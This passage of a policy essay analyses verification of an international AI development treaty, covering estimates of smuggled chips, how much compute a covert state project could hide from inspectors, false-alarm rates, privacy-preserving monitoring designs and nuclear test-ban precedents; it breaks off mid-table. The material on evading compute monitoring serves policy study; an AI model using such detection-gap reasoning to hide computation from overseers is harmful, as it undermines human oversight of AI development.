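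The records are not good enough yet. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. It comes from simulations based on indictments and investigative reporting. Smugglers have to get each chip out of the legitimate supply chain and then sell it in China, so the researchers could estimate the total from either stage and compare the results. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

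The gap between the low and high estimates is 1.3 million chips, more than twice the hidden cluster of 500,000 in the last section's example. Governments with access to the manufacturers' sales records could make better estimates than outside researchers. But a smuggled chip appears in those records as a sale to somebody else, and auditors would have to trace millions of sales made before any agreement began.

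The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute, and that the bureau in charge of export controls track sales of American chips. Both steps would be useful even without a treaty. If there were a treaty, the United States could check China's first declaration against its own figures.

### How much could stay hidden

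The most detailed public estimates of a covert AI project come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a deal between the United States and China to slow the development of superintelligence. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of AI compute is in data centres large enough to declare. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert a median of about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 0.1% and 1.4%. The plan's designers expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and the remaining 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

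The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. It covers the chips China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team thinks an American covert project could hide a similar share but has studied that case less closely. It also thinks it possible that neither government would attempt a covert project.

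The median of half a percent corresponds to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock of around 300 million. At the speed assumed earlier for a modern chip, 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents could complete a forbidden run very quickly.

| Share hidden | Chips, out of 300 million | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 2.3 hours | 10 days |
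| 0.5% | 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 2 days |
| 1.4% | 4.2 million | 10 minutes | 17 hours |

Real projects would be slower, especially if they spread their chips over several sites. Even so, every row would count as a failure under the standards of the IAEA and of MIRI, whose draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 operations. The chip balance would also have to be very accurate to reveal the median project. By the reasoning used for Rokkasho, auditors who want a 95% chance of noticing 1.5 million missing chips, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, need a standard error of about 450,000 chips. That is 0.15% of the world stock, while the IAEA allows an error of 1% at reprocessing plants.

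Plan A can tolerate hidden chips because the danger they pose depends on how much compute everyone else has. In the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so lawful researchers have about 200 times as much compute as the cheater. Plan A predicts that progress will depend mainly on compute, and Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's calculation that a state hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo likewise said in an interview that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

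For hidden sites, then, the plan in effect replaces the single-bomb standard with something closer to Nitze's. The lawful parties can stay ahead only if they keep building. If their stock grew a hundredfold while the hidden one stayed the same, a hidden share of 0.5% would shrink to 0.005%.

The argument is weaker on algorithms. Plan A asks companies to publish their research methods so that others can check them for danger, but a covert project could read them too. A Plan A co-author estimates that about 38% of all progress in AI capability would leak to covert projects in usable form under full openness, versus 7% if companies kept their methods secret. The plan tries to limit this leakage by relying on bigger clusters for most lawful progress, because those gains do not leak.

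The same author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or gets far enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%. This is an all-things-considered personal judgement, not a model output. It is lower than a colleague's estimate of about 50% that the deal breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years, but far higher than would be acceptable under the first-bomb argument.

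Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* uses another of the plan's estimates to argue that inspectors can ignore ordinary phones and computers. Training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of all those in the world, which no government could gather in secret. The plan's designers see a risk if production of consumer hardware approaches twice its current level. They suggest governments might then need a cap-and-trade system for the chips, or to have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI.

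### Objections to the estimates

Critics have mostly attacked the estimates' assumptions. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that the deal needs no trust between the parties, arguing that they would still have to trust each other's first declaration of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules for weighing evidence. Friedman adds that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many of the essential verification systems do not exist. The 0.5% estimate assumes competent execution, so it is a weak guide to how a system that nobody has built would perform.

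In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries more about declared data centres than hidden ones. He starts from Plan A's premises that total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. If such a burst would have taken a year at the start of the deal, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Detection that takes several days could then come too late. Davidson, who says he is no expert on verification, also doubts that monitoring could be reliable enough against a state determined to defeat it.

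The same growth in chips makes a fixed hidden stock less important and a sudden breach at a declared site more dangerous. In the nuclear cases, hidden sites were the weak point because inspectors could watch declared material closely and governments had time to react. Under Plan A, that might no longer hold by the late 2030s, and inspectors might need to detect misuse at known data centres within hours.

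Davidson would first freeze the chip supply and let capability rise through better software. That would leave less compute for a state to exploit if the deal collapsed. He acknowledges that the main drawback is that software is more likely than chips to reach covert projects. Governments that chose this course would therefore care more about the hidden 0.5%.

How much a cheater can hide also depends on how much evidence others need before they act. The plan's 0.5% is the share China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence, but nuclear inspectors may report a state on much weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could presume a serious violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation, or could make refusal itself a breach. If a few hundred thousand untraceable chips were enough to justify a demand for access,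 a covert project would have to stay smaller than the estimate suggests. This would also cause false alarms, because honest states will have lost, scrapped or badly recorded some of their chips too.

Somebody also has to decide when suspicion is strong enough to act on. At the IAEA, the board decides by vote. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of Plan A, complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of each side destroying the other's data centres. The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because both sides can use radar to check whether a missile is in the air. If they suspected cheating on AI, they would have no such signal and would have to rely on a panel of experts who might disagree.

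## What a strict detection goal costs

Experts would disagree less about suspected cheating if they could inspect any site they chose, but few governments would allow that. A stricter detection goal requires more access, so a goal strict enough to catch a single covert training run might leave rivals with no agreement. This is roughly what happened to the first attempt at a complete ban on nuclear tests.

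### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in Geneva in October 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). But a tremor might also be an earthquake, and the United States wanted inspectors to visit the site to determine which it was.

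The Americans first asked for 20 inspections a year, about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and lowered their request to seven in February 1963, according to a chronology in TIME. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev usually offered three and sometimes none.

Part of the dispute was confusion over what the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept two to four inspections, which he believed was Dean's offer. Dean, who had held the conversations without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten.

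If 20 inspections a year covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 such tremors a year. For a rough estimate of what those inspections could detect, suppose inspectors chose among the tremors at random and always recognised a test when they visited one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single hidden test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
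| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

The real odds were better, because inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first. Seismology was also improving, and in March 1963 The Harvard Crimson reported that these advances made Washington's insistence on inspections look unwarranted. Still, neither side proposed a quota that came close to a 90% chance of catching one test. The quotas make more sense as a deterrent to a series of tests, and for that purpose the difference between three and seven inspections mattered.

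Khrushchev had his own reasons to resist inspections. He called inspectors spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew even the two or three inspections he had accepted. The negotiators then agreed to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory.

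Burr and Montford consider that treaty a public health success because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers. They also think it contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine. An AI treaty that covered only what outsiders can easily verify might have a similar effect. If it limited only large new training runs, developers could put more effort into improving existing models.

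### Who decides what is adequate

*Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) separates monitoring, the gathering of information, from verification, a political judgement about whether a state has complied. Nancy Gallagher has studied the history of verification in this sense. As Daley summarises her work, evidence limits the range of reasonable opinion, because instruments have known detection limits and methods of evasion have costs. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

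Opponents of a treaty can exploit uncertainty about detection. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but estimates of how much this would help a cheater depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a complete test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and argued that any remaining possibility of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught. Some American officials would have accepted an "imperfect" system that discouraged cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one.

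Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, gives two reasons why states fail to agree on verification. Adversarial methods add to the pressure to cheat or spy, and opponents of arms control make the technical problems harder than necessary in order to block it. Both reasons should worry anyone who proposes a 90% goal for AI, since a critic can always describe one more way to hide chips. But a strict standard may still be right even if opponents of a treaty can exploit it, because a covert run might be dangerous enough to need one.

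### Access that reassures one side and exposes the other

Khrushchev's fear is the subject of a formal theory by two political scientists. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might secretly arm and a rival that might monitor it. If the rival catches the first state cheating, it can attack, impose sanctions or build up its own forces. Leaving out a discount for the future, cheating does not pay if:

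(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by having a deal, G is the cheater's gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward for compliance that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. As in the simpler deterrence formula, a larger gain from cheating calls for better monitoring.

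The model assumes that a successful programme reveals itself, because a newly armed state wants to bargain with its weapon. A cheater with a covert AI model might not reveal it, and would then lose its reward only if monitors noticed. The bracket on the left would shrink to τ, so monitoring would have to be even better.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons learn how to attack the base. If they learn too much, the inspecting state may do better by using the knowledge than by keeping the deal. So an agreement is possible only if:

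least openness that deters cheating ≤ most openness the inspected state can risk

A strict detection goal raises the left side without raising the right. But Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a rival would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing, and both sides save the cost of an arms race.

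Their most striking case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Verifying that the programmes had ended meant searching Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

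Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its army and air force because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen, but it accepted limits on battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Even monitoring from a distance can reveal too much. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* explains that the radio signals from a missile test help a rival calculate both how much the missile can carry, which the second SALT treaty limited, and how accurate it is, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union began encrypting the signals in the mid-1970s.

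Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Their cases include governments that refused inspections for reasons other than a wish to cheat, and governments have similar reasons to refuse inspections of AI. A data centre may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces on the same chips.

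### How doubt raises the standard

In August 2026 Daley described how these problems could make each other worse in AI. Even if monitors receive only summary records of a data centre's work, the records may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in chip availability may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with power use, hiring and satellite images, the records may reveal more, and AI systems ten years from now could learn still more from the same stored records. The inspected state would therefore restrict what it hands over.

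The other state now has less evidence and more doubt. Its own AI tools may recover some of the lost evidence, but they also make the inspected state more afraid of what a rival can infer. Officials and legislators who dislike the agreement cite the doubt as a reason for a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement less likely.

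This argument about incentives has not been tested on AI, because nobody has yet run an AI agreement. The test-ban talks support it only in part. Around 1959, the talks became more difficult when new data, which turned out to be misleading, seemed to show that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. But Washington's demand fell from 20 inspections to seven, and satellites later made the first SALT agreement possible without any inspectors. Better technology made agreement easier in that case because using it did not require the other side's permission.

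### What an alarm would mean

Inspectors also make mistakes, and a strict goal multiplies them. Suppose an AI inspectorate copied the IAEA's figures, with a 90% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and suppose a state cheats in 1% of the periods that inspectors check. Out of 10,000 periods:

1. The state cheats in 100, and inspectors raise the alarm in 90 of them.
2. It behaves honestly in 9,900, and inspectors raise the alarm in 495 of them.
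3. Of the 585 alarms, 90 are real, which is about 15%.

More than five in six alarms would involve an honest state. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would increase the share of real alarms only to 17%. Reducing the false-alarm rate would increase that share much more, but inspectors would then have to ignore larger discrepancies. The table assumes that errors in counting compute follow a bell curve, and that inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing 100,000 hidden chips at a 5% false-alarm rate.

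| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm means cheating | Hidden chips inspectors would notice 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 48% | 123,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 149,000 |

Governments could believe inspectors' alarms if the detection goal were set at a cluster with about 50% more chips. If negotiators insist on catching the smallest possible cluster, everyone may end up ignoring the warnings.

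The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how often states cheat, which nobody knows. An official who thinks the rival cheats in 10% of periods should consider the alarm 67% likely to be real, while one who thinks it cheats in 0.1% of periods should consider the same alarm less than 2% likely to be real. Two honest analysts could therefore look at the same evidence and give their governments opposite advice. If the agreement deters cheating well, most of its alarms will be false.

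Some false alarms would come from the chips themselves, because even an honest operator's results may not match when inspectors repeat a sample of declared work. Baker and colleagues explain that rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers, and that some models process a request differently depending on which other requests arrive with it. Operators can prevent most such differences by recording random settings, repeating whole batches and using whole-number arithmetic. Hardware faults are rare. The studies they cite found memory errors at rates of up to thirty per billion device-hours, or about 22 a month across a million chips.

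### Following up

When an alarm occurs, nuclear inspectors ask the operator to explain the discrepancy before they draw a conclusion. If the explanation fails, they investigate further, sometimes by remeasuring the plant's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive.

An alarm is much more likely to be real if a second check confirms it. If inspectors follow every alarm with an independent check that has the same error rates, the second check confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so a confirmed alarm is about 77% likely to be real. However, the chance of detection falls from 90% to 81%, and the calculation fails if one badly calibrated instrument causes both alarms.

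For AI, Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to a suspected violation. The inspecting side could first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission like the one the Americans and Soviets used. It could then sample more of the suspect data centre's work or interview more of its staff. Next it could ask for compliance tests that reveal more than a yes or no, or ask that people be allowed to read the operator's records, beginning with the operator's own employees. In an extreme case it could demand that some or all of the state's AI data centres shut down during the investigation. Partial penalties would discourage a state from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one.

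A shutdown matters because the example run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips takes only 29 days, and an exchange of letters could easily use up most of them. But if governments stopped work after every first alarm, they would stop more than five honest operators for each cheater. If they waited for a second check, about one shutdown in four would still be a mistake.

Someone also has to be willing to start an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, yet by 2018 no member had done so, according to NDU Press (2018). Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute the disuse of such inspections partly to powerful allies who protect the violator. They propose that anomalies in monitoring data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.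 At a 5% false-alarm rate, though, monthly checks on 100 compliant data centres would trigger about 60 inspections a year.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on MIRI's website, warns that a verification system stops deterring a state that can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement collapses if the state's rival treats every malfunction as cheating. It proposes that the parties agree in advance on an investigation that always ends by attributing the anomaly to either error or malice, but it leaves the procedure as an open question.

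### Measuring without exposing secrets

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests solving this problem by making inspections reveal less. The INF Treaty did this. After American negotiators gave up on inspections anywhere at any time, they proposed a sensor at the gate of one missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

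The MIRI working paper proposes something similar for data centres. Network taps would send the inspecting state only hashes, short digital fingerprints that reveal nothing about the data but stop matching if anyone alters it. The operator would keep the data and, when inspectors later picked some hashes at random, would have to feed the matching data into sealed on-site computers. These would check the work and release only an answer in an agreed form. Neither state would need to trust the other's chips. The aim is to install the system in existing data centres in weeks or months, at under 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally under 1%.

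Others propose AI inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes systems that would examine sensitive material and output only a harmless conclusion, and estimates that they are one to four years from use. Harack (2026) argues more generally in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

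These designs would reduce the trade-off but not remove it. A yes-or-no test reveals very little, as Baker and colleagues note, while outputs of a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm or some training data. The inspecting state will ask for longer answers after an alarm, and most alarms concern honest operators, so the protection would be weakest when an innocent party most needed it. Daley wants designers to measure what a system leaks over many queries, and to let the inspected state check what monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured such leakage in six limited tasks, under conditions very different from those of a treaty between hostile governments.

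None of this helps detect a secret data centre. To rule one out, inspectors may need to enter a military base, where they could learn secrets unrelated to AI. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose that both sides approve the inspection teams, which would pass on only information relevant to the agreement. This safeguard depends on the inspectors' discretion. After Iraq, a government might reasonably doubt that the team was free of the other side's intelligence officers.

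### When a loose agreement is worse than none

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted that a test ban with few inspections carried some risk, but thought the United States would face a greater one without any treaty. Defenders of a modest detection standard can make the same argument. It suits an agreement whose violations do limited harm, but may fail for a cap on AI training, because a state that obeyed while its rival cheated could end up worse off than with no cap.

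Let c be the chance that the rival cheats, p the chance of detecting it in time, D the harm of a missed violation and R the harm a state expects if there is no agreement. Signing is the better choice if:

c × (1 − p) × D < R

Suppose the chance c that the rival cheats is 10% and the benefit R of the agreement is 5. If a missed violation would do 10 units of harm on the same scale, the state should sign even if it could detect nothing. If the harm would be 100, the state needs a better than 50% chance of detection, and if it would be 1,000, better than 95%. In practice, c would rise as the chance of detection p fell, because weak verification tempts the rival to cheat, so the true requirements would be higher.

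New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, the text of a talk on verification, applies Nitze's test to nuclear weapons and similarly concludes that the margin for error is much smaller in nonproliferation than in arms control between superpowers. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also want AI violations detected before the cheater gains any meaningful advantage.

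But a strict goal is not always safer. If an unrestrained race would itself be disastrous, R is large and a government should accept weaker verification. With R at 50 instead of 5, the state facing a loss of 1,000 needs only a 50% chance of detection. Two governments could agree on every technical fact about monitoring and still want different standards, because one feared the race more and the other feared its rival more.

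## Whether AI has anything like the moment of first possession

How much a government should fear a rival's hidden training run depends on what the new model would let the rival do. A state that builds its first nuclear bomb can do something it could not do at all the day before. In a 2025 guest essay for AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn deny that AI offers any such moment.

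Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear weapons have a binary value because a state either has them or does not. Even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states treat its owner. They point to the American and Israeli strikes on Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, over a bomb that Iran did not yet have. Aircraft carriers, machine guns and combustion engines have no such effect, since their value depends on how well they perform. They group AI with these technologies and call its strategic value "continuous, not binary".

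If they are right, the first-bomb argument fails at its first step. A state that cheated on a training cap would have a better version of something everyone already had. Its covert run would resemble an extra warhead, so Nitze's tolerant standard would fit it better than the IAEA's. They concede that superintelligence might be binary if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. The concession matters because the people who most fear a covert run are usually thinking of superintelligence.

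### How abrupt the bomb was

History supports them on the bomb. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. For a chosen measure, it counts how many years of progress at the previous rate a new invention represents. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. If an invention takes it to 800 five years later, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

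AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by power per kilogram relative to TNT. It calculates that Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, arrived about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. Other assumptions about that trend still give more than 3,000 years. Chemical explosives had improved very little in the centuries since gunpowder. Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) notes that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was five million times.

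Few other inventions have produced such a large jump. The researchers looked at 38 trends, which they chose because they expected jumps, and found only ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its past trend. Two of their case studies concern AI. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a jump of even ten years, and AlexNet did not produce one in image recognition in 2012, though the researchers had only two earlier years of data.

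The atomic bomb brought an immediate jump in explosive power per kilogram, but its economic advantage took several years to appear. AI Impacts estimates that a bomb of the Fat Man type cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. These estimates are weak, and they compare a complete nuclear weapon with bare explosive. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* puts the wartime bombs at about the same cost per death as firebombing. A government in 1945 could have bought similar destruction with ordinary bombs and many aircraft. The same source puts nuclear bombs at about ten times cheaper per death by 1950, when the United States had more than 100.

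### Where governments draw the nuclear line

Defenders of the first-bomb comparison can reply that the line between nuclear and non-nuclear states is also partly a convention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a device before 1967, which were the states that had the bomb when diplomats wrote the text. India tested a device in 1974 and several more in 1998, but it is still not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

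Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, compares two ways of deciding when a state has become a nuclear weapon state. Traditionally, analysts counted a state from its first nuclear test, which is public and hard to fake. Since the early 1990s, they have increasingly counted a state as soon as it has a significant quantity of plutonium or enriched uranium, to avoid being surprised.

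Both tests misclassify some states. Most experts believe Israel has had working weapons since 1973 or earlier, apparently without ever testing one. India needed at least another year after its 1998 tests before it could claim a usable force. Counting material can credit a state with a bomb too early. In late 1993 American intelligence judged it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs. Asked in 2004 whether North Korea had made its plutonium into weapons, the IAEA's director general answered, "What's the difference?" Two years later North Korea's first test yielded less than a kiloton, the weakest first test by any country, and Hymans concludes that the country was still not a nuclear-weapon state. He also cites reports that documents North Korea handed over in 2008 showed it had lacked enough plutonium for a bomb in the early 1990s, although North Korea wrote the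 documents itself.

Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, replace the single line with a scale. Their time estimates are rough.

| Status | Time needed to reach a weapon |
|---|---|
| Latency: civilian capability without a weapons plan | More than 2 years |
| Hedging: a deliberate option that the state can give up | More than 6 months |
| Threshold: the means to make a first device quickly | 3 to 6 months |
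| Parts of a first device made | Weeks |
| Nuclear cores and warheads stored apart | Hours or days |
| Assembled weapons on missiles or aircraft | None |

States can stay at one stage for a long time. India spent years at the threshold after 1974, and Pakistan apparently kept the parts of its weapons separate in the early 1990s. The treaty forbids a non-nuclear state to "manufacture" a weapon but does not define the word. Levite and Dalton explain that governments wanted this gap because many would give up the bomb only if they could still build one in an emergency. A state can therefore stop a few months short of a weapon without breaking the treaty.

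Iran shows how unclear the scale can become. In February 2010 its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared the country a "nuclear state" because its scientists had enriched uranium to 20%, as *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (2026) recounts. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said it could be enough for ten bombs. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors should check such material every month. They have not done so since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June.

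The 440.9 kg is an estimate for 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much uranium there is now or where it is (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). It also does not know exactly where the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 is. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again in February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, and the United States and three European governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)). Seventeen months after the first strikes, inspectors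 cannot place Iran on the scale.

It can be unclear for years whether a state has nuclear weapons, and the IAEA avoids the question by looking for nuclear material instead of bombs. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly choose a compute limit without knowing exactly at what level of compute the danger begins.

But the reply does not refute Horowitz and Kahn. Hymans accepts that people draw the line, and still thinks they could not have drawn it anywhere they liked, because acquiring even a small arsenal is "a revolutionary act in international politics". The IAEA's 8 kg also depends on physics, since no amount of skill can make a bomb from a few grams of plutonium, and no comparable fact fixes a compute limit. And the step at the end of the nuclear scale seems real. Levite and Dalton think Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them open to attack,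 especially when they look at North Korea. (North Korea can also shell Seoul with ordinary artillery, so its bombs may not be the whole explanation.)

### Thresholds that AI might have

Another reply is that AI may have sharp thresholds of its own. Grace points out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often confuse two kinds of jump. One is the gain in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. The other happens inside a pile of uranium, which stays almost inert as workers add to it until each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split, and the reaction then grows by itself. Writers who expect sudden AI progress are usually thinking of the second kind, with AI systems that do AI research in place of the atoms.

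A little arithmetic shows why a smooth improvement could have an abrupt effect. Suppose each advance in AI makes possible a further advance r times as large. An initial advance of 1 then leads to a total of:

1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If r is 0.5, the total is 2. If r is 0.9, it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once r reaches 1, the formula sets no limit on the total, though in practice a shortage of chips or ideas would eventually stop the growth. A state whose covert run raised r from 0.9 to 1.1 would have crossed an important threshold, even though its models had improved only a little. AI's value could therefore be continuous today and still have a threshold later.

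Nobody has shown that r is near 1. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 and found that it might be doubling the pace of progress, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

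Tom Davidson, the critic of Plan A, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the assessment leads him to expect full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but makes him only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow. In his account, better models supply more research labour, but that labour must then produce more research overall, and the research must produce better models. The second step may be the weak one, because research needs chips for experiments as well as labour. A doubled pace rules out the view that a chip shortage cancels the gains from the start, but shortages could still slow progress later.

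Chip shortages would hurt a covert project more than a lawful one, because the covert project has to hide every chip it uses. If progress depends heavily on experiments, r would probably be lower in a hidden data centre than in an open one. If it depends mostly on research labour, a few thousand hidden chips running AI systems that do research might be enough.

Other thresholds could come from what states do with AI. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) discuss capabilities that could overturn deterrence, imagining one state that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker state loses more by attacking the leader's AI projects than by tolerating them. If AI soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, an early attack starts to look attractive. Pruet and colleagues treat these as limiting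 cases and do not say which is more likely. They place "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few narrow fields such as cyber security, between these two cases. None of the national security experts they interviewed felt confident of predicting the outcome.

Pruet and colleagues also suggest how gradual progress could produce a sudden advantage. Some military moves look good for several steps and then turn out badly, as when an army changes its supply routes and leaves itself exposed. Suppose the harm appears at the twelfth step. A planner that looks eight steps ahead will fall into the trap, while one that looks twelve steps ahead will avoid it and can set similar traps for others. Raising the planner's depth from eleven steps to twelve would then matter far more than raising it from eight to nine. Pruet and colleagues do not show that real conflicts work like this. If traps come at many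 different depths, each improvement in planning would avoid a few more of them, and the advantage would grow gradually.

As a more concrete example, Pruet and colleagues consider a case in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, while the United States would still be building submarines designed to evade the older sensors. The sensors would improve smoothly, but at some point the fleet would stop being safe. Pimpale's forecast of cheap satellites and interceptors implies a similar threshold for prices, though in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he adds that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt a disarming strike.

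These thresholds are plausible, but they differ from a first bomb in two ways that matter for inspectors. A state may cross one without knowing it. It would also reach the thresholds for research, hacking and submarine hunting at different times, so no single model would mark the moment of possession.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The first-bomb argument may not need a threshold at all. A steep enough curve could give a cheater a large lead from a small head start. The best-known evidence of steepness is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. In METR (2026), an update from January, the organisation gave about seven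 months for the period from 2019 to 2025. A lead in time translates into a ratio of task lengths:

ratio = 2^(lead in months / doubling time in months)

| Lead | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Ratio if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
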